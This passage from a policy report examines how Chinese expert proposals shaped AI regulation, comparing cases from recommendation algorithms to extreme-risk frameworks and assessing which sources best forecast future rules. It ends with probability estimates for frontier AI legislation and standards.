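The framework matters most for companies if TC260 turns its list of risks into technical standards, as it quickly did after the first version. In January 2025, four months after that version was published, the committee released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Within nine months of the plan, some of those standards, on labels for AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

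TC260 then set up a separate working group for AI safety, known as WG9, which opened its membership to outside organisations in March 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the group's remit is to study the state of AI security standards, propose a system of standards and carry out research. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to an agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European office that follows Chinese standards. The regulator is therefore directly involved in the committee that the experts join.

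WG9 met during TC260's "Standards Week" in Zhuhai from March 31 to April 3, where AI security was the main theme, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). On May 12 and 13, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended WG9's second full meeting of the year, in Shanghai. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that they discussed 16 proposed national standards. Such proposals can take a long time to come into force. The standard for chatbots did so two years after its first draft.

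Sheehan says that the list of risks in version 2.0 now serves as the roadmap for batches of new standards, and that WG9 leads many of them. But the framework covers risks from hallucinations to chip supplies, so a long list of standards could still leave out weapons and loss of control. The subjects of the standards will be better evidence of official priorities than their number. A test for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, would be the first sign that companies have to act on the experts' warnings.

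### The emergency plan

Extreme risk also appears in documents issued above the ministry level. China's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and epidemics, among the emergencies the state should prepare for. The plan tells government bodies how to prevent and handle disasters, so it gives model developers no specific duties. It doesn't necessarily refer to runaway AI either, because the Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security. A large data leak or a failure in an AI system that runs a power grid might count as an AI security incident.

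In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held its second study session on AI. According to the official account, AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and China needs systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Framework 3.0 lists much the same measures. In March 2025 China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, had compared AI to Pandora's box and called for cooperation with the United States.

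Singer and colleagues think the Politburo session suggests that the people around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The session took place two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, which is consistent with that. But the emergency plan already mentioned AI, and DeepSeek's success in January had given the leaders their own reasons to think about what powerful Chinese models might do. Advisers also write confidential reports, and the public record shows only that the leaders and the advocates were saying similar things at about the same time.

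### Agenda or diplomacy

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents two observers' differing impressions of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. One of them, Paul Triolo, described a major change in Chinese thinking about safety. Xi spoke at the conference, and a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo concluded that China had largely accepted that the most capable AI needs dedicated safety institutions, and was now working out how to divide up the tasks.

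People close to the regulators, however, told Alvin Wang Graylin that safety in practice meant security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Company laboratories treated safety as following government rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Graylin expected that proposals for cooperation based on loss of control would fail. Several of the people he met also argued that American chip controls made Chinese models less safe, because they left companies with less computing power for tests. That may be partly true, but it also suits people who want more chips.

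Framework 3.0 came out two months later with a principle devoted to preventing loss of control, so Triolo's reading looks better on paper. Other evidence still supports the view that the texts serve diplomacy. Each version of the framework comes with an English translation. The third praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that China and 28 other countries founded in July 2026. It also accuses unnamed countries of using export controls to cut off the supply of AI technology, a complaint that has little to do with how a company should test a model.

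Sheehan and Singer nevertheless consider version 2.0 mainly a domestic document. TC260 published it at a Chinese event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different AI initiative. The first version had also already led to domestic standards. According to Wen, version 3.0 is not compulsory, but regulators can judge companies against it, so a sensible company will try to meet it anyway.

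China can write the framework partly for foreigners and still use it to shape domestic standards. But the evidence that it does so is weaker for extreme risks than for other subjects. The standards that have come out of the framework so far concern labels, which the CAC had wanted since 2019. No one has yet seen the same process produce a requirement on weapons or loss of control.

### Who can test and who can decide

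A regulator that wanted such a requirement would still need someone to carry out the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in China, where the bodies that know how to evaluate the most capable models often have no power over companies, and those with power lack the skill. The analysis finds the same problem in the United States and predicts that it will hold back the planned dialogue between the two governments.

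The CAC decides which chatbots reach the public, but its experience is in content. The NDRC coordinates policy and knows more about data centres than about model behaviour. The foreign ministry represents China abroad and relies heavily on outsiders such as Xue Lan's institute. The state security and police ministries understand cyberattacks, but the technical institutes do not seem to have the working relationships with them needed for tests under secret conditions. CnAISDA brings many of the experts together but gives them no authority.

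Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable Chinese institution for testing advanced models, because it trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. But he found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its results affect the CAC's decisions. It also competes with the companies whose models it would have to judge.

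Officials partly acknowledge the problem. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

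That system could narrow the gap without a new agency, since the CAC can supply the authority and the institutes can supply the skill. The CAC already makes companies test their chatbots for forbidden content. To extend this to extreme risks, it would need tests that measure those risks and third parties that companies can't easily influence. It would also need a way to reach models that companies use internally, which the filing duty does not cover.

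## When expert proposals become rules: the cases compared

Officials took up the six subjects for different reasons, and they used very different amounts of what experts had proposed.

| Case | What drew officials in | Who first proposed the key idea | Advisers' distance from the state | Adopted | Dropped or missing | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2021 | Toutiao's news feed, then anger over delivery riders | Party press (human control of feeds); sociologists and Renwu magazine (harm to riders) | CAICT close; sociologists and reporters had state employers but no known part in the drafting | Manual intervention, off switch, workers' clause | Compulsory variety in feeds | Fairly strong for the workers' clause, weak for the rest |
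| Algorithm registry, 2021 | The recommendation rules, then ChatGPT | Law professor Liu Deliang, 2016 | No known part in the drafting | Filing, with short public entries | Public checks on companies' algorithms | Weak |
| Deep synthesis, 2022 | Face-swap video and the Zao app, 2019 | Tencent Research Institute, 2020 | Company that the rules would bind | The term, perhaps the wide scope | Tencent's request not to rush | Strong for the term, weak for the scope |
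| Chatbots, 2023, and companion AI, 2026 | ChatGPT; reported harm to users | Scholars, companies and law firms, with no clear first | From government advisers to regulated companies | Duties of effort instead of guarantees, narrower scope | Unknown, since the CAC has not published the comments | Moderate |
| National AI law, from 2023 | Push for control before ChatGPT, then the State Council's 2023 plan | CASS team (first full draft, 2023) | Close; some advise the government | Nothing traceable in national rules | Negative list and National AI Office, so far | Almost none |
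| Extreme risks, from 2021 | Foreign summits and safety institutes, then incidents abroad | Scientists, from the late 2010s | Close: Tsinghua, a state academy, a former vice minister | Loss of control as a category in official frameworks; CnAISDA | Duties for developers | Moderate for the subject, weak for the wording |

As far as the public record shows, officials never began work on a rule because an expert had recommended it. Experts helped work out how to respond to problems that had already caught officials' attention for other reasons. The delivery riders' case comes closest to an exception, since sociologists had described the problem for years, but officials acted only after a magazine article angered the public.

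Closeness to officials does not explain who succeeded. The scholars who wrote draft AI laws include government advisers, yet they have the least evidence of influence, while the clearest success came from a company that officials were about to regulate. This may be partly because a new term is easier to trace than an ordinary clause. The last column therefore reflects how visible an idea was as well as how much it mattered.

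Three proposals that would have restrained officials have not been adopted so far. Liu Deliang wanted the public to be able to check algorithms, the CASS team wanted a new office to take over work from existing ministries, and a later critic of the registry wanted limits on what the CAC may demand. Sheehan describes a wider pattern in which the rules give Chinese citizens meaningful protection from companies but not the same protection from the party-state. A few proposals can't prove much, but it seems sensible to expect less of ideas that would mainly burden the agency that has to adopt them.

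### Mokry's study of foreign policy experts

The most systematic evidence on when Chinese experts matter comes from foreign policy. In *Chinese Scholars and Think Tanks' Constructions of China's National Interest* (2026), Sabine Mokry, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg's institute for peace research, asked when university scholars and think tank analysts influence what the government says China's interests are. According to a notice of the book by the Columbia-Harvard China and the World Program (2025), she used frame analysis, which looks at how a text describes a problem and what answer it offers, on 150 official foreign policy statements, and combined it with a quantitative content analysis of 4,000 expert publications.

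Mokry concluded that experts' influence depends on how close they are to the state and on how clearly the state signals that it wants their advice. Her earlier doctoral dissertation, *The construction of China's national interest* (2023), developed the argument and explains the measurements. It used a smaller collection of about 100 statements, over 500 think tank reports and 2,000 journal articles, according to Leiden University's *If you want to understand China, read what Chinese scholars are writing* (2023).

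Mokry judged closeness by formal ties and personal contact. She considered who supervises an institute, whether its experts sit on government advisory bodies or have worked for the government, whether they win state research grants and official honours, and how often they meet policymakers. She treated closeness as fixed during the years she studied because it usually changes slowly.

Demand can change faster. The state may signal it to a whole profession, or for a single topic, mainly through calls for research funding. The main signal to think tanks was a January 2015 guideline in which the party and government told agencies to publish their research needs and take think tanks' findings seriously. More money followed. The signals to university scholars turned negative. In a speech in December 2016, Xi called teachers "engineers of the human soul" who should support the party, and from 2017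 universities dismissed or disciplined many more academics. Mokry also counted the topics in the National Social Science Fund's calls for major projects from 2013 to 2021, and found that the share for international studies fell after 2016 and that references to party ideology rose steeply.

She credited experts with influence when a change appeared in their publications before it appeared in official statements and the two were closely linked in substance. For example, the scholar Liu Jiangyong wrote in 2013 that China should actively take part in drafting and refining international rules, two years before the government said it was doing more of this. The dissertation found 36 such cases for scholars and 85 for think tank analysts.

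| Position of the experts | Share of scholars' 36 cases | Share of think tank analysts' 85 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the state, high demand | 67% | 22% |
| Close to the state, low demand | 25% or 8% | 23% |
| Distant from the state, high demand | 8% or 25% | 35% |
| Distant from the state, low demand | 0 | 19% |

The dissertation's text and tables give two of the scholars' figures in opposite order, so it is unclear whether closeness or demand mattered more for them. Scholars who had both clearly did best. Among think tanks, contrary to Mokry's expectations, distant institutes had the largest share when the state wanted advice, and demand made almost no difference to the close ones. She suspects that a signal to keep quiet affects experts more than an invitation to speak, because they stay wary even when the state seems welcoming.

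These figures are shares of the successes she found, so they do not show how likely a proposal is to succeed. Close scholars had most of the scholars' successes, perhaps partly because they published more.

*Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry 2025) gives examples from the later research. The Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies answer to local governments and have few formal ties to the central leadership. After the 2015 guideline, their reports described problems in global economic governance and how China could help reform it. The government then gave the subject more weight. But the dissertation had listed this reform among the official changes that did not appear in expert writing, so the finding may depend on the larger collection of texts.

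Wang Yiwei is her example of a close expert at a time of low demand. In 2016 Wang argued that China should learn from how America built influence, by offering solutions that other countries could use. From 2021 the government launched global initiatives on development, security and civilisation. The link is plausible, but five years is a long gap, and Xi did not give his speech to the universities until the end of 2016.

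Some of the dissertation's matches are looser still. Mokry counts a 2012 overview of regional trade agreements as influencing a change in official language seven years later, and an article on security in Pakistan as a step towards a new view of regional integration. Even by this generous standard, she found that experts had influenced only about a quarter of the official changes on global governance and regional policy, the two subjects she examined most closely. Sometimes the official statement came first and the experts followed. She notes that the study covers what the government says, which may differ from what it does, and that the pandemic kept her from interviewing the experts.

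### Closeness and demand in the AI cases

Mokry's account fits AI policy best where officials asked for help. The CAC commissioned the industry alliance's work on recommendation algorithms, and the resulting pledge closely matches parts of the rules. Demand from officials also explains why advocates of AI safety got their association when they did, which their closeness to officials can't. They had held much the same views and posts for years, but got the association only when the government needed a body to represent it abroad.

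However, demand for expert advice has to be measured separately for each subject. The state has wanted less from scholars since 2016, judging by the signals Mokry used for universities. Yet the CAC relied heavily on law professors when it wrote its first AI rules, because officials knew little about the technology and needed advice.

The national AI law fits Mokry's theory worst. The scholars who hope to draft it are close to the state, and the State Council listed the law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, which is about as clear a signal of demand as officials give. By Mokry's theory, these scholars should have had the most influence of all. It may be too early to judge, since some of her matches took several years and the first full draft dates from August 2023. The plans may also show demand for a law but not for any particular version of it.

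Other cases fall outside Mokry's theory. She did not study companies such as Tencent, which supplied a new word for deepfakes when nobody in government had publicly asked for one. She also treats demand as a signal from the state to experts, but journalists and angry readers created the demand for rules on delivery work.

Closeness, too, would probably be better measured by ties to the bureau writing the rule, if outsiders could find out about them. Each CAC bureau has its own circle of advisers, so a professor with state grants and a seat on a science ministry committee would count as close in Mokry's scheme but might never see a CAC draft.

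Her results concern official language, so the closest AI case is extreme risk, where experts' concerns have entered official texts but developers have no new legal duties. Companies' promises have been weak too. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them by October 2025. DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that renewed their own version of the commitments that year.

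Even a speech by Xi Jinping can leave the direction of policy unclear. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thought that Xi's speech might lead to more technical research on safety, or to tighter control of the industry. Experts on either subject could take such a speech as an invitation to make proposals.

### Other explanations

Public anger explains the timing of some rules better than anything experts wrote. The CAC issued its first rule on deepfakes within months of the outcry over the Zao app. But anger is little help in predicting what a rule will contain, and no comparable outcry in China preceded the safety frameworks or the relaxation of the chatbot rules. Even after an outcry, officials may not use an existing proposal. The rules on search engines that followed the Baidu scandal left out the registry that Liu Deliang had called for.

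Bargaining between ministries accounts for clauses that have little to do with the lead agency's work, such as the separate article on competition in the recommendation rules. It may also explain why the AI law has stalled, since several agencies would have to agree on who enforces it. But Singer and Sheehan connect the delay with the broader turn towards economic growth after ChatGPT, which could have stopped the law even if every ministry had agreed. The evidence for bargaining is mostly which agencies signed the final text. Almost any clause suits some ministry, so it is easy to credit a clause to a ministry after the fact.

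Company lobbying would explain why so many revisions lower costs, but in 2023 scholars asked for much the same changes as companies, so the final text does not show whose request counted. Cases where companies wanted something that scholars or the public did not are more informative. Tencent asked the government not to rush into regulating AI-generated media, and the CAC regulated it anyway. The companion AI rules became stricter on virtual partners for teenagers, a change that loses companies customers. Lobbying may reduce the cost of complying with a coming rule, but it did not stop one in these cases.

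Ideas also came from abroad. Chinese scholars and officials have studied foreign policy for decades, and Sheehan mentions earlier exchanges with economists from Eastern Europe and industrial planners from Japan. Most early Chinese articles on deepfakes relied on American research, and China modeled CnAISDA on foreign safety institutes. Foreign influence is only partly an alternative to expert influence as an explanation, because experts usually bring the foreign ideas to officials. But it does mean the experts deserve less credit for inventing them. The adviser who told the CAC about New York's directory of algorithms was describing an existing tool, and officials built a registry with a very different purpose.

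Most of these explanations cover different parts of a rule, so several can be true at once. But they are rival explanations for the clauses that scholars, companies and the economic ministries all wanted to soften in 2023. Nobody outside the government has the evidence to say how much each group influenced those clauses.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Researchers on American policy have more direct evidence than scholars of Chinese policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used computers to extract the evidence that people cited in public comments on possible AI regulation, from formal references to passing mentions. The CAC invites comments but has not published them. Scholars of Chinese policy have to infer intentions from public messages and successive drafts, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out.

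Interviews fill some of the gap, but advisers may exaggerate their own influence. The advisers who told Sheehan that the Renwu article prompted the workers' clause had less reason to, because they were crediting a magazine. Participation is easier to establish for technical standards, because TC260 names the people and organisations that drafted them, though not who wrote which clause.

Confidential contacts between scholars and officials can hide a scholar's influence, or make an article that followed an official's tip look like the source of a policy. The party-state also sends signals abroad through its experts, according to IFSH's *Scientific Expertise and Political Power in Chinese Foreign Policy* (2025), an account of a discussion of Mokry's book in Berlin. Some articles that look like proposals may therefore be announcements.

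Similar wording is good evidence of influence only when the words are unusual. "Deep synthesis" qualifies, but "controllable" is too common. The order of events can mislead too. Someone applying Mokry's test to the registry could easily credit Liu Deliang, though the CAC may instead have copied its own filing system for blockchain services.

Mokry and Sheehan both started from official texts and looked for earlier expert proposals, so neither counted the proposals that failed. Mokry's method does show how many official changes had no earlier expert proposal, but Sheehan's does not.

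### What experts supply

Across the six cases, experts most often supplied terms, tools and details. Agencies adopt terms readily because doing so commits them to little, so a borrowed term is a poor guide to how strict a rule will be. They adopt tools less readily, since officials tend to choose ones they already know how to use. Filing became part of the AI rules, while the negative list has so far stayed in the scholars' drafts.

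Experts' largest and least visible contribution is probably the details of the rules, such as how many test questions a chatbot should face, how often it may refuse to answer and which parts of a conversation count as sensitive. CAC officials lacked the technical knowledge to settle all these details alone. Experts also showed them which demands no company could meet, such as a guarantee that all training data is true.

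Experts seldom determined whether or when the government acted. Many scholars wanted faster work on an AI law in 2024, but the State Council left the law out of its 2025 plan. Critics of the April 2023 chatbot draft won large changes to its content, but the CAC still issued a rule three months later. The sociologists and the AI safety scientists helped bring a new subject to officials' attention, but both groups depended on events outside their control.

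## How well expert writing foretold past rules

A forecaster has to start from experts' proposals and judge which will become rules. Sheehan traces adopted rules back to their sources, and hopes this will also help predict what Chinese regulators do next. In 2019, a reader of Chinese law journals had many proposals about algorithms but no rule to compare them with.

### Traceability and hit rate

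Traceability is the share of adopted provisions for which someone can find an earlier expert proposal. Hit rate is the share of expert proposals that officials later adopt. Both measures count the same matches between proposals and provisions but divide them by different totals.

Traceability, the share of a rule's provisions that match earlier proposals, can be much higher than the hit rate, the share of proposals that end up in the rule. Suppose scholars publish 200 proposals about a new technology, and a ministry then issues a rule with 10 provisions, each matching a different proposal. Traceability is 100% (10 of 10), but the hit rate is 5% (10 of 200). A forecaster who had predicted that every proposal would be adopted would have been wrong 190 times.

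The forecaster could do better by picking only some of the proposals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 200 proposals rely on tools the ministry already has, and that 8 of the 10 successes are among them. Predicting that only those 40 will be adopted gives a hit rate of 20% and misses the other two successes. Expert writing is therefore much more useful to someone with a good way of selecting from it. A study that starts from adopted rules can suggest ways to select, but can't test them, because it leaves out the proposals that failed.

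Nobody has counted the failed proposals on AI. The closest actual figures are for internal reports. The top leader comments on roughly one in a hundred of them, and even a report that receives a comment is far from becoming a rule. Traceability can also be well below 100%, as it was in Mokry's study.

Any count of expert proposals that became rules would depend on what qualifies as a proposal. Almost every Chinese rule would match "AI should be controllable", so a fair test can include only specific mechanisms. The count also needs a deadline, since regulators may later adopt a proposal they have not yet taken up.

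### Lead times

Lead time in the table is the gap between the first public proposal of an idea and the public draft of the official text that includes it. The table also lists some official and press sources for comparison.

| Subject | Early source | Public draft | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Liu Deliang, 2016 | August 2021 | About 5 years |
| Human control of news feeds | People's Daily editorial, December 2016 | August 2021 | 56 months |
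| Labels on AI-made video | The CAC's own rule, November 2019 | January 2022 | 26 months |
| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent Research Institute, May 2020 | January 2022 | 20 months |
| Protection for delivery riders | Renwu exposé, September 2020 | August 2021 | 11 months |
| Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as subjects for rules | Central Committee outline, December 2020 | August 2021 and January 2022 | 8 and 13 months |
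| Algorithms that manage riders | State Council statement, July 7, 2021 | August 27, 2021 | 51 days |

A long lead time is hard to use in forecasting. Nothing in Liu's 2016 proposal showed when a registry would appear, so someone who heard it that year and bet every year that one would appear within twelve months would have lost at least four times before winning. The State Council's statement gave far less notice but was a much safer basis for a bet.

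The lead times also depend on how thoroughly someone searches. Finding a call for a registry earlier than Liu's would lengthen the lead time without making anyone better at forecasting. The 11 months for the riders' clause would become several years if counted from the sociologists' surveys. The lead times are also measured only to the draft, so they leave out the time before a rule takes effect. Companies did not have to follow a rule on "deep synthesis" until January 2023, 32 months after Tencent's report.

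### From draft to final text

Once the CAC publishes a draft, the range of possible dates becomes much narrower.

| Rule | Public draft | Final text | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 27, 2021 | December 31, 2021 | 126 days |
| Deep synthesis | January 28, 2022 | November 25, 2022 | 301 days |
| Generative AI, including chatbots | April 11, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 93 days |
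| Facial recognition | August 2023 | March 2025 | About 19 months |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | About 6 months |
| Companion AI | December 27, 2025 | April 10, 2026 | 104 days |

The first two intervals end on the date of signature. The CAC published the deep synthesis rules online 16 days later, and counting to that date would make the interval 317 days. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) gives the consultation dates for companion AI, and Digital Policy Alert gives the adoption date.

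Four of the six rules were final within about six months of their drafts, and five within about ten. The exception is the facial recognition rule. In February 2024, Sheehan listed facial recognition alongside subjects China had already regulated, but the final text took another year. Six rules are too few for a reliable average, and the table contains only drafts that the CAC completed.

A draft can stall for years. The CAC first asked for comments on an overhaul of the State Council's regulation on internet information services in January 2021. It asked again on July 3, 2026, after revising the text to fit the amended Cybersecurity Law and the earlier comments, according to its notice. The CAC can complete its own rules with the agreement of a few other ministries, but a State Council regulation also needs the cabinet's approval, so the intervals in the table probably don't apply to it.

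A draft rule is evidence that an agency with the power to make rules has decided to make one, though an expert paper may contain a better idea. The draft also shows who is in charge and what kind of legal text to expect, and so how large the fines can be. It already contains most of the final wording. In the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, chatbots and companion AI, the ministries kept the subject and main tools of their drafts.

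A draft is a weaker guide to how strict the final rule will be. Published criticism of the draft helps, but mainly in predicting which clauses ministries will relax, as it did with the chatbot and companion AI rules.

### A forward test

The CASS model law of August 2023 allows a fairer test because it came out before anyone knew what officials would do. The table shows what had happened to ten of its specific mechanisms by December 2026.

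A mechanism counts as adopted if a binding national text imposes the same kind of duty, even if its scope differs somewhat. It counts as partly adopted if it exists only in a much narrower form, in a voluntary framework, or in officials' practice. City and provincial bills don't count. The third column shows whether official texts already contained the mechanism in August 2023, because predicting what already exists deserves little credit.

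| Mechanism in the 2023 draft | Status in December 2026 | Already official in August 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for AI on a negative list | Partly adopted: the CAC approves public chatbots in practice | No |
| National AI Office | Not adopted | No |
| Filing for other AI products | Adopted, for services open to the public | Yes |
| Ethics review within institutions | Adopted | Yes, in draft |
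| Outside supervisors and a yearly report for foundation models | Not adopted | No |
| Cutting off customers who break the law | Partly adopted: chatbot companies must act against users | Yes |
| Human takeover of high-risk systems | Partly adopted: voluntary safety frameworks | Yes, in ethical norms |
| Sandbox with reduced liability | Partly adopted: test platforms | No |
| Presumed fault for developers who neglect their duties | Not adopted | No |
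| Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue | Not adopted | No |

The CASS draft was a poor guide to what the government would do next, though it reflected existing policy well. Officials had adopted two of its ten mechanisms in full and four in part, a hit rate of 20%, or 60% if partial adoption counts in full. But four of the ten were already official. Of the six new ones, officials had adopted none in full and two in part.

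Several of these marks are open to dispute, and the one for permits is the hardest to settle. Pi and colleagues describe the algorithm registry as a form of approval before market entry, and so close to a permit. In September and October 2026 it added 133 generative AI services, including one companion AI service and three that run on phones. But the CASS permit would have depended on how dangerous a product was and would have covered research, whereas the CAC approves ordinary chatbots and does not require approval for unreleased models. The CAC also began withholding approval at about the time the CASS draft came out, so even on a generous reading the two developed in parallel. Marking permits "not adopted" would leave one partial success among the six new mechanisms.

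The sandbox is also a doubtful example of expert writing foretelling a rule. The companion AI rules, in force since July 15, 2026, promote "sandbox" platforms for AI safety, Xinhua reports. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, described the platforms as places for innovation, testing and evaluation. He did not mention reduced liability, which was the main attraction of the CASS version.

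Filing might count only as "partly adopted", because CASS wanted it for nearly every AI product. Ethics review can more safely be counted as adopted, since the rules of March 2026 made it compulsory for AI work that may pose ethical risks, according to Latham & Watkins. However, the science ministry had begun work on it before CASS published anything. The draft rules on companion AI would have required human takeover, but the ministries removed that duty.

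The score also depends on the choice of mechanisms. Adding general principles from the draft, such as safety or respect for privacy, would have raised it without making the draft any more useful for prediction. Three years is also a short time in which to test a proposed law. If the legislature passes a general AI law, several of the failures could become successes at once, although the fate of the 2005 CASS privacy draft is not encouraging.

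### Forecasts of an early AI law

Forecasts about the AI law itself have done badly whenever they gave a date. Global Times expected the legislature to review a bill in 2023, and the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 were no more reliable.

Some outsiders were more cautious. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), the collection of commentaries on the CASS draft, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI expected a "likely lengthy and complicated process", and Graham Webster warned that official drafting projects sometimes falter. The law firm Bird & Bird counted three expert drafts by March 2025 and thought a unified law might take years. These forecasts have been right so far, though one as vague as "years" is hard to get wrong.

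Others mistook an early stage of lawmaking for a late one. In June 2025, Werner's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* treated calls from members of the legislature as a proposal by the legislature itself. Members call for many laws that never reach a vote. In November, Werner added a correction explaining that China had instead amended its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI. The University of Hong Kong's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) says the amendment passed on October 28.

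The amendment was easier to predict than the law. In September, NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2025) said that the October session might review it. This forecast was based on the legislature's procedures, looked only a few weeks ahead, and proved correct. But the article on AI was added late, so even someone who expected the amendment to pass could easily have missed that it would mention AI.

Forecasting platforms, where people give probabilities for future events, have almost no record on Chinese AI regulation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025), opened on May 1, asked whether new binding national measures on AI would take effect between that day and the end of the year. On a plain reading, the answer was already known, because in March the government had published rules on facial recognition and AI labels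 that would take effect on June 1 and September 1. The question would therefore have tested little more than whether forecasters read Chinese official announcements. RAND later suspended it, and no outcome or probability is on record.

In 2026 officials themselves repeatedly promised faster legislation. That summer, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi wanted to speed up the AI law and offer a model of governance with Chinese characteristics. These promises have not yet produced a bill.

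Bills that are about to become law can be tracked through the legislature's plans and reviews rather than through expert writing. People's Daily Online's *China's top legislature to review draft law on Antarctic activities, environmental protection* (2026) reports that a law on Antarctica was in the legislature's plan for 2026 and had been reviewed in December 2025 and June 2026. The legislature passed it on November 6, after a third review. At the same session, it ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but the laws it adopted did not include one on AI.

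AI is entering laws on other subjects. In August 2026 legislators reviewed changes to the Road Traffic Safety Law that include a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A forecaster who watched only for a bill called "AI law" would have missed both that chapter and the article in the Cybersecurity Law.

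### The party press as a signal

Sheehan followed the campaign against recommendation algorithms by counting state media articles, and in that case the count gave years of warning. However, Sheehan notes that some coverage only explains decisions already made. The count can rise before a decision or after one, so someone has to read the articles to tell which.

The Policy Change Index automates a similar idea. Chan and Zhong (2018) built it from the full text of People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, and a later version of their paper covers 1951 to early 2019. Their program learns from five years of the newspaper which kinds of article the editors put on the front page, then predicts the front-page articles in the following quarter. If its predictions are much worse than before, the editors have probably changed their priorities. The index measures the size of this drop each quarter,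 as Dataconomy's *Machine learning with a twist* (2018) explains.

Forecasting policy from propaganda depends on the party preparing the public before it acts. *The "Value" of Propaganda*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, argues that changes in propaganda often come before changes in policy for this reason. The Policy Change Index project says this pattern allows short-term predictions.

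The index picked up enormous changes. According to the South China Morning Post's *Predicting Beijing's thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People's Daily*, it registered the 1958 start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign to modernise the economy, and the three unsettled years after his death in 1976. A rule about chatbots would hardly move an index of everything People's Daily prints. The index also gives a single number for all policy, so a high value shows that something is changing but not what. And historians can find an important event near almost any peak, so matching peaks to known events has the same weakness as tracing rules back to proposals.

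Counting a single term avoids some of these problems but still gives no hit rate, because nobody has checked how many subjects People's Daily attacked without any rule following.

### Plans, party documents and draft standards

Central party documents have a better record on AI, though a very short one. The December 2020 outline named two AI applications, and draft rules on both followed within 13 months. But the outline also listed many other tasks, and how many of those became rules is unknown.

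Legislative plans listed the AI law in 2023 and 2024, but these listings were a poor guide to its timing. Omission from a plan was more informative, since no bill appeared in 2025. A legislative calendar that gives a month for a bill is stronger evidence of progress than a listing in a plan.

Draft standards are the best guide to technical detail, as the stable thresholds for testing chatbots showed. They may also help to identify which subjects will be regulated. In late 2025 TC260 was preparing guidelines on companion AI while the CAC was preparing its rules, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The guidelines gave little extra notice, but they confirmed that the regulator was serious about the subject.

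### Which source predicts what

A published draft is the best single source for almost everything. The ranking below applies before a draft exists. It is based on a handful of cases, and a different set might change the order.

| To predict | Best guide | Next best | What expert writing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Central party documents | Party press and public outcry | Early notice of harms, with many false alarms |
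| Wording | The same agency's older rules | Draft standards, for technical terms | An occasional new term |
| Instrument | Tools the agency already uses | Legislative plans, for laws | The right tool, sometimes with the wrong purpose |
| Strictness | Draft standards, where they exist | Legal limits on ministry fines | Little until a draft appears, then the clauses likely to soften |
| Timing | The legislature's calendar, or a recent State Council order | Central party documents | Almost nothing |

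Expert writing is most useful for predicting which topics will be regulated, because scholars often describe a problem before any ministry mentions it, and for predicting how strict a rule will be once a draft is out. It does not rank first in any row of the table, though. Older rules predict wording better because officials reuse their own phrases.

The sources are more useful for forecasting when read together. By early 2021, anyone who had read the Central Committee's outline, the CAC's rules from 2019 and the industry alliance's slides could have forecast a binding rule on recommendation algorithms, with an off switch and staff who intervene by hand. The registry would have been a reasonable guess, but the clause on delivery riders would have been hard to foresee until the State Council's statement in July.

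## Forecasting Chinese frontier AI policy from expert writing

Chinese experts now propose laws, tests and international agreements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The earlier cases suggest that most of these proposals will not become rules soon, though some are much more likely to than others. The table lists four questions that can be settled by a fixed date.

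| Question | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will China pass a comprehensive AI law? | End of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Will TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issue tests for extreme risks? | End of 2027 | 35–45% |
| Will a binding rule require such tests before release? | End of 2028 | 15–25% |
| Will China license AI development by computing power, or halt it? | End of 2028 | 2–5% |

The percentages are this reference's estimates as of early December 2026. Each comes from multiplying the chances of the steps that would have to happen first. Those chances are judgements based on a handful of past cases, and someone who weighed the cases differently could reasonably halve or double the smaller percentages.

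### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

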